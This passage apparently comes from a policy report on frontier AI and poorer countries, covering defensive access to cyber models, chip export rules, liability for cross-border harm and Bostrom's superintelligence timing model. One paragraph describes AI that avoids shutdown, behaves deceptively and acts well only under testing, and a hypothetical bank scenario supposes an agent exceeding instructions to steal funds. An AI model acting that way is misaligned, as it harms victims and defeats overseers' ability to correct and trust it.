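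A country that Anthropic denies access could accept these reasons, since an attack would hurt it too. It has much less reason to accept the argument from rivalry. Anthropic wrote in April that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead" in AI, and the US government gives similar reasons for its export controls. Keeping a weapon from a hostile army is a serious aim, but Malawi is not anyone's rival in AI, and its hospitals should not be left easier to attack so that the United States can stay ahead of China.

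The argument for a fair claim to defensive access runs roughly like this:

1. Advanced models make attacks cheaper everywhere, including in countries that had no part in building them.
2. Defenders can't keep up for long with tools much worse than the attackers'.
3. Developers can share their best tools, or what the tools find, at a modest cost.
4. So they owe exposed countries a fair chance of protection, and should refuse a request only because of the risk it poses or because someone else needs the help more.

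The IMF's expectation that attackers will target regions with weaker defences supports the first step (see "Exposing countries to dangers they did not choose"). Anthropic could object that a company that restricts its model has endangered nobody, and that competitors would build similar models anyway. That is a fair reply to a demand for compensation but a less convincing reason to refuse protection, because a duty to relieve serious need doesn't depend on who caused the need. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, and thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would need the best defensive tools.

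Some organisations still have to get access before others. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack on the partner could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way is sensible if the aim is to protect as many people as possible with 150 places, but it leaves small countries among the last to get access. Malawi has little more than 20 million people, so an attack on a purely Malawian system could not affect 100 million. Yet losing the country's only payment system would hurt Malawians more than losing one of many banks would hurt Americans.

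### A central bank asks for the model

Suppose the central bank of a poor country runs the system through which all the country's commercial banks pay each other. An attacker who got in could stop wages from reaching people or steal the country's reserves. The central bank asks Anthropic for a model that can break into this system, so it can find the weaknesses before an attacker does.

The company now has a procedure for such requests. Its guide for applicants, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, describes three levels:

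| Level | What it allows | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malicious software, confirming suspected flaws, responding to attacks | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and writing attack tools | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | High-risk tests of critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks | None |

The bank could probably get the first level quickly, and Anthropic thinks this is enough for most operators of critical systems. A realistic break-in test would need one of the higher levels. For Red Team Access, a government team has to name its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and show professional certificates, published work or a report of an earlier test. The team also needs background checks and secure logins. A bank with three overworked security staff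 might fail because nobody paid for them to take the certification exams. At the highest level, US officials take part in the review.

Cost is a smaller obstacle than it looks. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens (the word fragments a model processes) and $125 per million output tokens. If a thorough test used a billion input tokens and a hundred million output tokens, which is only a guess, it would cost $37,500. A central bank can afford that, though a district hospital may not be able to. Anthropic has committed up to $15 million to the cyber defence of state, local, tribal and territorial governments in the United States, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*. A fund of the same size for public bodies in poorer countries would be a tiny fraction of the value of the shares the company plans to give away.

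There are good reasons for caution about the bank's request. Thieves who can't break into Anthropic's computers might steal the bank's login instead. Central banks in other countries may use the same payment software, so an attack that works on this bank's system could work on theirs. The bank's government could order the bank's staff to use the model against journalists or a neighbouring country. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, from October, lists the risks of diversion and compelled access among the grounds for rejecting an organisation.

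The bank might hesitate too. By default, Anthropic keeps data from users in the programme to watch for misuse, and these records could include a list of the payment system's weaknesses. A government on bad terms with Washington may not want to give such a list to an American company.

The bank therefore has a strong claim to a good test, but a weaker claim to operate the model itself. An approved security firm could run the test and give the bank its findings and repairs. Anthropic already allows this as a "managed service", in which the customer never types a prompt or sees the model's raw output. This arrangement would remove much of the risk of theft and suit a bank with few experts. But the bank has to find and pay a firm it trusts. If no approved firm will work in the country, the case for giving the bank direct access is much stronger.

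### Sharing repairs, publishing criteria, notice and appeal

Sharing repairs instead of models avoids most of the danger of misuse. By June the first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and everyone who uses the affected software can benefit once its makers repair them. Anthropic reports that checking, disclosing and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them. A published repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, so an organisation that updates slowly may be in more danger than before. A payment system with custom code gets no repairs for that code unless someone tests it.

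Developers can also share what they have learned. Anthropic planned in May to brief the Financial Stability Board, a body of leading finance ministries and central banks, on weaknesses that Mythos had found in the financial system. TechCentral's *Anthropic to brief financial regulators on Mythos AI risk* (2026) notes that South Africa is a member. No low-income country is a member, so central banks in those countries would have to rely on others to pass the information on.

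Applicants can now read in the published criteria what evidence they need. This is a clear improvement on April, when Capitec had to go through Amazon's cloud business before it could talk to Anthropic. But Anthropic also considers the "legal and regulatory environment" an organisation works in, a phrase vague enough to let it rule out a whole country without naming it. If Anthropic published how many applications it received and refused from each country, outsiders could see whether this was happening.

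Giving users advance notice of a withdrawal can conflict with security. The June order reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, took effect at once and contained no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In a real emergency, a week's notice would also give attackers a week to exploit the model, so a guaranteed replacement would serve users better. Contracts could require the developer to move customers to an older model immediately, so that a clinic's translation service got somewhat worse instead of stopping. Developers have no good reason to refuse several months' notice when a withdrawal is not urgent, as when they retire an old model.

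An applicant that Anthropic turns down may apply again after seven days, but the company's guide mentions no appeal to anyone outside the company. Anthropic accepts that US officials should be able to block unsafe models, but wants them to use a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A central bank seeking access could reasonably ask Anthropic to meet the same standards. The company has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large projects like Glasswing, and such a body could hear appeals. But it could not overrule US export law, so a foreign bank would still need some way to challenge the US government's decisions.

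### Open-weight models as insurance

A government can download an open-weight model, which nobody can then withdraw. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI put the gap between open-weight and closed models in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

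These gaps are small for most purposes. A ministry that lost access to its closed model and switched to a good open-weight one would be roughly six months behind, which is good enough for translating leaflets or sorting benefit claims. But that delay may matter a great deal to a central bank under attack.

The ministry has to arrange this insurance before something goes wrong. A large model needs expensive chips. If the ministry rents them from an American company, a US order might cut off access to them too, so it may need its own machines or a share in a regional pool (see "The means to test, govern and respond"). Its staff have to connect the model to their systems and check that it handles local languages. They should probably also run the service on it for a few days each year. A downloaded model also becomes outdated, and its maker may not release the next one. Choosing between American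 and Chinese models also carries risks (see "What bargaining power outside countries have").

Open-weight models also make attacks easier, since users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't monitor their use or recall a dangerous model. If open-weight models were still six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity, they would have matched Mythos Preview in October or November 2026, or somewhat later if Mythos was an unusual leap. After that, criminals could download a model with similar capabilities. Poorer countries have a lot to gain from open-weight models and may also be among the first victims of their misuse.

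Restricting access to a model gives defenders a head start only until attackers have an equally good one, which is a strong reason to give more defenders access early. On the same estimate, an organisation that received Mythos in April had at least six months to repair its software, while a bank that first qualified in October may have had a few weeks. The IMF likewise calls containment temporary and no substitute for lasting defences.

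### The November 2026 rule on remote use of chips

A country that wants to run its own models needs chips, and the US government can refuse permission to export those too. Its main target is China. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to a branch elsewhere. The Commerce Department's export-control office, BIS, confirmed this in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But a Malaysian company could buy the chips, put them in a data centre near Kuala Lumpur and rent computing time to a Chinese developer over the internet.

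A new rule closes this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips have needed a licence since 19 November if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or any other place under a US arms embargo. The embargo list has long included very poor countries such as South Sudan. The owner of the Malaysian data centre may have to choose between keeping its Chinese customers and receiving its next shipment of chips.

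The rule also affects people who have nothing to do with China. Exporters now need a licence to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Sales to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports them. An exporter can therefore supply a Microsoft data centre in São Paulo without a licence, but needs one to supply a Brazilian university in the same city. Brazil may end up controlling very few of the many chips located there.

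The US government has a reasonable case for the first part. A ban on selling chips to Chinese companies achieves little if they can rent the same chips in a neighbouring country, and BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent this. The large estimates of chip smuggling into China also make the worry about resale credible. But the Brazilian university has smuggled nothing, and if reporting is enough for American companies, the government could offer similar terms to foreign buyers that let inspectors check where their chips are. *Voice and Access in AI* recommends this kind of bargain, which it calls "safety assurance", where countries outside the centres get more access in return for meeting the leading states' security concerns.

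The rule does not single out Malawi, and BIS notes that it formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have limited chip sales to most of the world. For a country as poor as Malawi, money and electricity are much bigger obstacles than American licences. Malawi could still be affected indirectly, because Chinese developers train some of the best open-weight models on chips they rent abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, expects to put out major releases half as often if it loses those chips entirely. Countries that rely on Kimi as a fallback would then have to make do with an older model.

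## Exposing countries to dangers they did not choose

A country can do without frontier AI and still suffer from it. If criminals use a model like Mythos to empty a bank in Malawi, the depositors may never have used AI or heard of the company that made it. Some philosophers think it can be wrong to put people in such danger even if nothing happens to them. That would give countries outside the leading AI centres a complaint that doesn't depend on need, equality or contribution. The argument has three premises:

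1. People may expose others to serious danger only with their consent, or on terms they could reasonably accept.
2. Developing frontier AI exposes people everywhere to serious danger.
3. Most of these people have not consented, and nobody has assured them of a share of the gains.

If all three are true, the exposure is unjust until someone changes the terms. Developers could change the terms by making models safer, sharing the gains or promising compensation, so the argument does not have to lead to a ban.

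### How much danger people may impose on each other

The first premise allows for acceptable terms because banning all risk would make ordinary life impossible. Every driver slightly raises the chance that a stranger will die. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick could not find a principled way to decide how small a chance of harm can violate someone's rights. Forbidding acts whose expected harm (its probability times its size) is above some limit doesn't solve the problem in Nozick's tradition, because even stealing a penny violates a right there, so there is no minimum harm to use as the limit.

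Nozick considered three ways to treat a risky activity: ban it, allow it if those it harms get compensation, or allow it if everyone it endangers gets compensation. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) compares the last two with an example about air travel. Ten million people live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one-in-a-million chance of a severe injury from falling debris, so about ten of them will be hurt, and compensation for each injury is $500,000. Compensating the ten victims would cost $5 million, the same as giving all ten million people 50 cents in advance.

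The example tests the theory of the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Some of Scanlon's followers judge a risk from the position people are in beforehand, when each faces only a tiny danger. From that position, nobody has a reason to prefer one payment to the other. But one victim, an Amish farmer named Jeb, loses an arm, and Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell him that he has already received his 50 cents. Other followers judge the risk from the position of whoever will foreseeably get hurt, and on their view people may fly only if Jeb gets close to full compensation.

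A depositor in Malawi is in much the same position as Jeb. Criminals using AI will almost certainly rob someone, but nobody can say whom. Like the 50 cents, free use of a chatbot would be welcome to everyone but would not make up for a victim's lost savings.

AI companies could reply that people accept the dangers of driving because driving benefits everyone. Charles Fried, whom Nozick discusses, suggested that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks, since each gains the same freedom. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has a similar view. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, each person has a right not to be put at risk, but other considerations can override that right if her exposure belongs to "an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage".

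Driving passes this test fairly well, because most people who face the danger can also drive. Nozick noted that children are an exception, since a child who dies on the road never gets the benefit. AI passes only in part, because it could work to Malawians' advantage without being equitable. They can use chatbots, and a vaccine designed with AI might save many of them. But they can't expose Americans to a comparable danger, they will probably receive a small part of the gains, and some may be harmed before the benefits arrive.

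Nozick's theory also gives developers some protection. As Handfield explains in *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance*, it holds that people deserve compensation if they lose out because others forbid them to do something that only might cause harm. On this view, if poorer countries could ban frontier development, they would owe the developers money. Requiring developers to insure themselves would be easier to justify.

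### Why the same attack does more damage in a poorer country

In July 2024 criminals attacked a technology company that served hundreds of small banks across rural India. They used ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. According to FinDev Gateway's *FinDev Guide to Mythos*, written for providers of financial services to the poor, the attack disrupted payments at nearly 300 institutions. Customers could not pay digitally or withdraw cash, though nobody reported financial losses. India's national payments operator had cut the company off from its network to stop the attack from spreading, and reconnected it about a day later.

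Many countries could not respond as quickly. FinDev Gateway cites an IMF finding that emerging and developing economies often have inadequate cybersecurity rules for finance, and that many have no national strategy or dedicated regulations. In an IMF survey of 51 such economies, published in 2023, 64% did not require financial firms to test their defences. Banks also tend to run old software alongside newer systems connected to the internet, and many rely on the same few cloud companies, so one successful attack can affect them all.

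A stoppage also hurts poor customers more. A family in London with a month's savings and a second bank card can get through a week without its usual bank. A market trader in Lilongwe who keeps all her money on her phone can't buy stock on the first morning, and by the third day her children may be missing meals. She might lose $30 in the week while the London family loses $200, so comparing losses in dollars would make the London family look harder hit.

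Poverty offers some protection too. Villagers who trade in cash aren't affected when a payment app fails, and criminals have usually preferred victims who can afford a large ransom. AI is weakening this protection by making attacks cheap enough that small victims are worth robbing, and the IMF expects attackers to look for weak defences. Governments are also weakening it by moving payments online. Alleyne (2026) reports in *PM hails BiMPay as step toward digital economy after first transaction* that Barbados launched BiMPay, an instant payment platform, in June 2026. Barbados is a high-income country, but with fewer than 300,000 people it has few spare specialists or alternative systems.

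The danger to Barbados's banks is so far mostly a forecast. Barbadian regulators found no measurable evidence that AI currently threatens the financial system as a whole, although they want closer monitoring (Joseph, 2026, *AI no immediate threat to financial system, CBB report finds*). *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) explains why a government may reasonably act before it has proof. Someone who has checked that a revolver is empty can say he knows it is unloaded and still refuse to let anyone point it at his head and pull the trigger. Scientists should judge early evidence of a danger as carefully as any other evidence, but a government can act on less evidence when a mistake would be very harmful.

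A developer might say that countries with weak defences are to blame for their own losses. Nozick's account of compensation partly supports this, because the person who causes a loss pays only for what a reasonably careful victim would have suffered. A bank that ignored a free software patch for a year should get less compensation. But it would be unreasonable to expect a rural bank to employ as many security specialists as Standard Bank, which has 350.

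### Pandemics and loss of control

A pandemic can reach rich and poor countries alike. Someone who used AI to help make a dangerous virus could release it anywhere, and travellers would carry it to other countries. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened the safeguards on a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. Poorer countries might still suffer more deaths even if they were equally exposed. Andrew Levin and colleagues found in 2022 that COVID-19 was roughly twice as likely to kill an infected person of a given age in developing countries as in high-income ones.

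Countries would be most equally exposed to danger if people lost control of a very capable AI system. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, argues that superintelligence is possible, perhaps soon. If developers fail to give it goals compatible with human welfare, almost any other goal would give it a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, which could end in human extinction. The evidence includes experiments in which existing models behaved deceptively despite their developers' efforts. Safety tests may miss the problem, because no set of tests covers every situation and a capable model might behave well only while it is being tested.

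Häggström puts the danger at more than 10%. Others think it is far smaller, and nobody has a reliable way to measure it. But with eight billion people at risk, even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. Häggström hesitates to rely on this calculation alone, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd conclusions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a risk of up to 2% from AI development as a whole. If companies instead took a separate 2% risk with each new model, humanity would have less than an even chance of surviving 35 of them.

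People who face the same danger may have reason to accept different amounts of it. Suppose a woman values her future at 100 without advanced AI, at 110 if AI goes well, and at zero if everyone dies. On average she benefits only if the chance of extinction is below about 9%. If AI would raise the value of her future only to 101, the limit is about 1%. So if most of the gains go to rich countries, people elsewhere have reason to tolerate less risk. Someone with an incurable disease that AI could help to treat may have reason to tolerate more (see "Whether poorer people lose more from haste or from delay").

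People might also lose control of AI slowly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate dangers. If people kept handing decisions to AI until they could no longer take them back, countries that depend on foreign systems might lose control first.

Nobody could compensate the victims of extinction, so prevention is the only adequate response to this danger. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that such dangers give governments an international obligation to regulate AI, and that existing rules deal piecemeal with narrower problems such as privacy and discrimination. If this is right, a country such as Barbados could complain to the American government before anything went wrong. It would struggle to get a hearing at the International Court of Justice, because neither the United States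 nor China accepts the court's general jurisdiction.

### The consent of eight billion people

Häggström compares AI companies to a taxi driver who reaches a canal as the bridge is opening. Jumping the gap would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks his passengers first, whereas the heads of AI companies have asked almost none of the people they may be endangering.

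AI companies could not get everyone's agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a rule requiring the actual consent of everyone exposed to a risk would let any resident stop anyone else from driving through town. A worldwide version would give each of eight billion people a veto over every large project, including vaccination campaigns. Companies also cannot treat the use of their products as consent, because a clerk who uses a chatbot has not agreed to a higher risk of a pandemic.

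Häggström's alternative is collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. Such an election in the United States would leave out people in other countries. Governments could consent for their own citizens by treaty, though it is doubtful that a dictator can consent for people who never chose him (see "Who should have a say, and how international forums measure up").

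For now, AI companies largely decide which dangers other countries are exposed to. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that much of the danger could come from a few decisions, such as whether to begin a large training run or release a model. In 2024, 16 companies promised in Seoul to define which severe risks they would treat as intolerable. Their promise is better than having no limits, but it lets the people who profit choose how much danger others must live with. According to *Ethical risk for AI* (Douglas et al., 2025), people can be at ethical risk when they depend on someone else's decisions about an AI system and could be wronged or harmed if that person fails to act responsibly.

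Nozick thought that people may sometimes act without others' consent when it is impossible or very costly to obtain, provided they compensate the victims afterwards. But he doubted that this was enough if people would live in fear even knowing they would be compensated, if money couldn't make up for the injury, or if the person responsible might be unable to pay in full. He also saw that compensating victims only for their losses leaves all the profit with whoever took the risk, whereas in a normal sale the other side would have bargained for a share. So even a libertarian has a reason to think that countries exposed to danger without their consent are owed more than their losses.

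### A hacked bank in Barbados

At an AI safety summit in Bridgetown in November 2026, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados spoke on behalf of countries like hers. allAfrica (2026) reports that she agreed that a frontier AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency.

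Suppose an AI agent breaks into a bank in Bridgetown and sends $10 million abroad. The bank spends another $2 million on repairs, and its customers lose $1 million of business while it is closed. Who should pay the $13 million depends partly on why the agent attacked. If the agent was working for the developer and went beyond its instructions, the developer is like the owner of an escaped tiger, whom courts traditionally hold responsible however strong the cage was. If one of the developer's customers told it to rob the bank, that customer is the thief, and a court would ask whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable. If criminals were running a downloaded open-weight model, the bank may find nobody to sue.

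The bank also has to prove which agent carried out the attack. Its records may show only that the attack came from a rented server in Frankfurt, while the developer holds the records that link it to a model and an account. American law lets people in foreign lawsuits ask a US court to order the release of evidence, but this helps the bank only if it knows which company to name and the company has kept the records. Barbados could require developers to keep such records and to report dangerous failures. At the Bridgetown summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

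Even if developers kept perfect records, some losses could not be traced. Hansson describes 1,000 people exposed to a chemical that raises their rate of leukaemia from 1% to 1.5%. About 15 fall ill, five of them because of the chemical, but no doctor can tell which five. Similarly, if AI raised the number of bank thefts in the Caribbean by half, regulators could work out that AI caused a third of the thefts, but many of the banks could not prove that AI caused theirs.

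No-fault insurance would help these banks. In the motor schemes that Handfield describes, drivers give up the right to sue a careless driver and instead collect from an insurer without having to prove fault. They usually receive less than they would from a successful lawsuit, but they are almost certain to receive something. A fund paid for by AI developers could work similarly, covering part of the losses from every theft in the region.

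If the bank sues, a Barbadian court would probably hear the case because the loss happened there. But if the bank was the developer's customer, its contract may require disputes to be heard in California and cap the damages. A developer with no property in Barbados might also ignore the court. The bank could then ask a California court to enforce the judgment. Courts there generally enforce foreign awards of money, though not fines, if the foreign court was fair and had proper authority over the defendant.

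Even if victims abroad sue in the United States from the start, a court there may decline to hear their claims. After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, a federal court in New York sent the victims' claims against the American company Union Carbide back to India. The Indian government claimed more than $3 billion and later settled for $470 million.

A company worth over a trillion dollars can pay $13 million without an insurer, but a smaller developer may not be able to. Insurers would find it harder to cover a fault that let agents into hundreds of banks at once, because they make money by covering losses that happen separately. Many cyber policies also exclude major attacks backed by a foreign state, so an insurer might refuse to pay if spies had hijacked the agent.

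The stolen money would be hard to recover. Hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 and moved much of it through casinos in the Philippines. Years later, the bank was still in court trying to get most of it back. Barbados could instead demand a deposit before a developer sells anything there. But if a fifth of Barbadians each paid $20 a month, the developer would earn only about $13 million a year, and it might leave rather than deposit $50 million. A single deposit covering the whole Caribbean would be more realistic (see "What bargaining power outside countries have").

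### Satellites, reactors and the climate

Governments have already agreed to pay for some kinds of harm that cross borders. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches an object into space is liable for damage the object does on the ground, even if nobody was careless. The state is also liable when a private company launches a rocket from its territory. The injured country can make its claim through diplomats without going to court first. The United States and China are both parties, so both have accepted roughly the kind of liability for rockets that Mottley wants for AI agents.

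In January 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, Cosmos 954, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada spent about 14 million Canadian dollars on the clean-up and claimed about six million. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay three million, without admitting liability. Canada was rich and the satellite was undoubtedly Soviet, yet Canada recovered only about a fifth of its costs, after three years. Barbados would probably find it harder to prove and press a claim for harm from AI. The space liability convention covers only death, injury and damage to property, so a similar treaty for AI would have to add losses such as frozen accounts.

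Treaties on nuclear power make a plant's operator liable, again without proof of fault, and require it to carry insurance. In return, they generally allow a limit on what it must pay and send claims to the courts of the country where the accident happened. Under similar rules for AI, Barbadians might have to sue in California for a limited sum. The treaties also protect only people in countries they cover. The Soviet Union belonged to none when its Chernobyl plant exploded in 1986, and it paid other countries nothing.

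American nuclear law has a more useful feature for AI. Each plant carries its own insurance, and if an accident costs more than that covers, every reactor operator in the country must contribute. The two layers provide about $16 billion. A similar pool of frontier developers could pay for a disaster too large for one company to cover, and victims would not always need to prove whose model had caused it. The developers would also have a reason to monitor each other's safety.

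Climate change shows what can happen when payment is voluntary. Poorer countries campaigned for decades for help with "loss and damage", the harm from warming that they can't prevent or adapt to. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, they stated that its article on loss and damage gave no basis for liability or compensation. A fund followed in 2023, with initial pledges of about $700 million. Anil Markandya and Mikel González-Eguino had estimated that such damage would reach $290 billion to $580 billion a year in developing countries by 2030, so the pledges would cover less than a day of it. Countries don't have to prove fault to get money from the fund, but rich countries decide how much to put in. More negotiation may not help quickly either, since the climate talks in Antalya in November 2026 ended without an overarching agreement (allAfrica, 2026).

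### The power to switch a model off

Mottley wants the power to cut off a model to be "a condition of the sale". A ministry can easily arrange this for its own purchases with a contract that lets it stop using a model at any time, without penalty, and get its data back. Blocking the model for everyone in Barbados would take a law and the help of internet providers, and some users could still get around the block.

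Neither power would stop the agent that robbed the bank if it was running in an American data centre. Barbados would need the developer to shut it down, so the developer would have to keep an emergency contact available at any hour and be obliged to act within minutes. The developer would also need a way to check that the request was genuine, or criminals could use the same contact to have a bank's defences disabled.

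Cutting off a model can also do damage. In the Indian attack, isolating the technology company protected the national network but left customers of the banks it served unable to make payments. A government that blocked a model everywhere might stop a clinic's translations along with the misbehaving agent. It might also be tempted to block models during protests or before an election, as some governments already do with the internet. The law could limit both risks by requiring a judge to approve any block that lasts more than a day or two, and by letting the government suspend one service at a time.

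## Whether poorer people lose more from haste or from delay

A government that blocks a dangerous model also blocks whatever good the model was doing. The people who decide how fast to develop AI face the same problem on a much larger scale. A mistake could kill people in every country if they build superintelligence too soon, but the longer they wait, the more people will die of diseases that it might have cured.

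In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Disease, ageing and other causes kill 170,000 people a day, and he argues that people alive today would gain on average from building it fairly soon, even at a large risk. He considers only people who already exist, and mainly how long and how well they would live.

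### A rule for launching superintelligence

The simplest version assumes that the world must either launch superintelligence now or never do so.

1. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. World life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30, and Bostrom rounds the difference.
2. With it, medicine might keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At a constant rate, average remaining life is one divided by the rate, or about 1,400 years.
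3. If the launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, average remaining life after launching is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years.
4. This is more than 40 years as long as *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The general rule also allows for quality of life. Launching is better for people now alive if

*risk of catastrophe < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)*

where m0 and m1 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q0 and q1 are the quality of life before and after. If life afterwards were twice as good, the limit would rise from 97% to 98.6%. If success added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the limit would fall to 33%.

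The 97% therefore comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. Bostrom accepts that few people would take a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them at once. He also tries making each extra year worth a little less than the one before, using a typical value from health economics. In the simple choice above, that would lower the limit only to about 93%, too small a change to satisfy anyone who found 97% absurd.

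### Waiting for safer systems

Developers could also wait while researchers make superintelligence safer. In Bostrom's next model, the risk falls by the same percentage each year, and waiting is worthwhile until the fall in risk no longer makes up for the people who die in the meantime. His formula gives these results for a starting risk of 50%:

| Fall in risk each year | Launch once the risk is down to | Time to wait |
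|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

A long wait is most worthwhile when progress is moderate. When progress is very slow, waiting achieves too little, and when it is very fast, researchers soon finish most of the work.

These waits are probably too short. In the model, an average of 40 remaining years implies that 2.5% of people die each year, or about 200 million. The real figure is about 62 million, or 0.8% of the world's population, because most people die late in life. With realistic death rates, which rise as today's population ages, the wait of 9.4 years becomes roughly 17.

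In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that researchers learn most about safety once they can study the actual system. He assumes this progress is very fast for some weeks or months, fairly fast for about a year, and then slower. So he suggests moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing for a few months or years before using it widely. Developers should also test it repeatedly and use the results to decide when to end the pause, which helps only if they are willing to wait when it fails a test.

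### Whether priority to the worst off favours speed

Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain, and the old and sick also can't wait long. This is plausible for individuals, such as someone with an incurable disease.

The answer is much less clear for whole countries. Poorer countries have younger populations, so their people may have more years left and more reason to be patient. Bostrom replies that the gap in life expectancy at birth between rich and poor countries, which can exceed 25 years, narrows after adjusting for age but does not close or reverse.

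His own shortcut, which subtracts median age from life expectancy, suggests that it can reverse. Life expectancy is about 67 in Malawi and the median age is about 18, which leaves 49 years. In Japan the figures are about 85 and 49, which leaves 36. About 0.6% of Malawians and 1.3% of Japanese die each year, so Japan would also lose about twice as large a share of its people during a year's delay. Many of Malawi's deaths come from malaria, HIV and complications of birth, which existing medicine can prevent or treat. Donors could therefore save many of the Malawians who would otherwise die during a pause, but they could do much less for Japan's very old.

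The result also depends on what makes someone badly off. If people with few years left are worst off, priority goes to the old, which favours speed. If the worst misfortune is to die before about 70, priority goes to the young, who could lose most of a normal life in a catastrophe. Bostrom rejects the second view because a healthy 71-year-old still has good reason to want more years. That is true, but it is compatible with thinking it worse to die at 20 than at 75.

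Saying that poor people have "less to lose" is also risky, because outsiders may undervalue lives unlike their own. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The people who made decisions for them underestimated how much they wanted to live. A planner in Washington could easily make the same mistake about a farmer in Malawi.

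### If the gains do not reach everyone

In 2020, Bostrom and two colleagues called for advanced AI to benefit everyone. He has since noted that the leading country's citizens might benefit more than others, but he leaves that question aside. For poorer countries, how the benefits are shared may matter more than when advanced AI arrives.

One can add it to the simple rule. Let *r* be the chance that the gains reach a country, L0 the years its people have left without them, and L1 the years they have left with them. If the launch goes well, they can expect *r* × L1 + (1 − *r*) × L0 years on average, so launching is better for them if

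*risk of catastrophe < 1 − L0 / (r × L1 + (1 − r) × L0)*

The table uses an invented country where people have 35 years left.

| Chance that the gains reach the country | Highest acceptable risk if success means 1,400 years | Highest acceptable risk if success means 55 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.5% | 36% |
| 50% | 95% | 22% |
| 10% | 80% | 5% |
| 1% | 28% | 0.6% |

If success means living 1,400 years, even a small chance of benefiting is worth a large risk. If it means 20 extra years of life, countries can easily disagree about whether the risk is worth taking. A 20% risk would be a good bet for a country sure to benefit from success and a terrible one for a country with a one-in-ten chance of benefiting, even if the two agreed on every fact about the technology. If the first country launched anyway, it would be forcing a bad bet on the second.

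The table leaves out quality of life, progress in safety and the value of later generations. It assumes the gains reach either all of a country or none of it, although a cure might arrive in the capital twenty years before it got to the villages. It also assumes that countries the gains don't reach are no worse off. If superintelligence destroyed a country's export industries and left it unable to buy medicine, success could shorten lives there. On the other hand, factories in India might copy a new drug and sell it cheaply in Malawi, whatever its inventors wanted.

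The owners of the technology and their governments largely decide how far the gains reach, so a poor country can object to the terms without objecting to the technology (see "Sharing the gains"). It also has a different reason to want delay, which is to gain time to negotiate better terms. Suppose ten years of negotiation would raise its chance of benefiting from 10% to 50%. At the model's exaggerated death rate, a quarter of its people would die in the meantime. Leaving catastrophe aside, if those who benefited had 55 remaining years of life, the country's people could still expect an average of 42.5 remaining years with the delay, compared with 37 without it. If those who benefited had 1,400 years, the averages would be 548 and 172. But a pause would not secure such a deal by itself, and a few companies might use the time to strengthen their hold on the market.

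### What people want, and people not yet born

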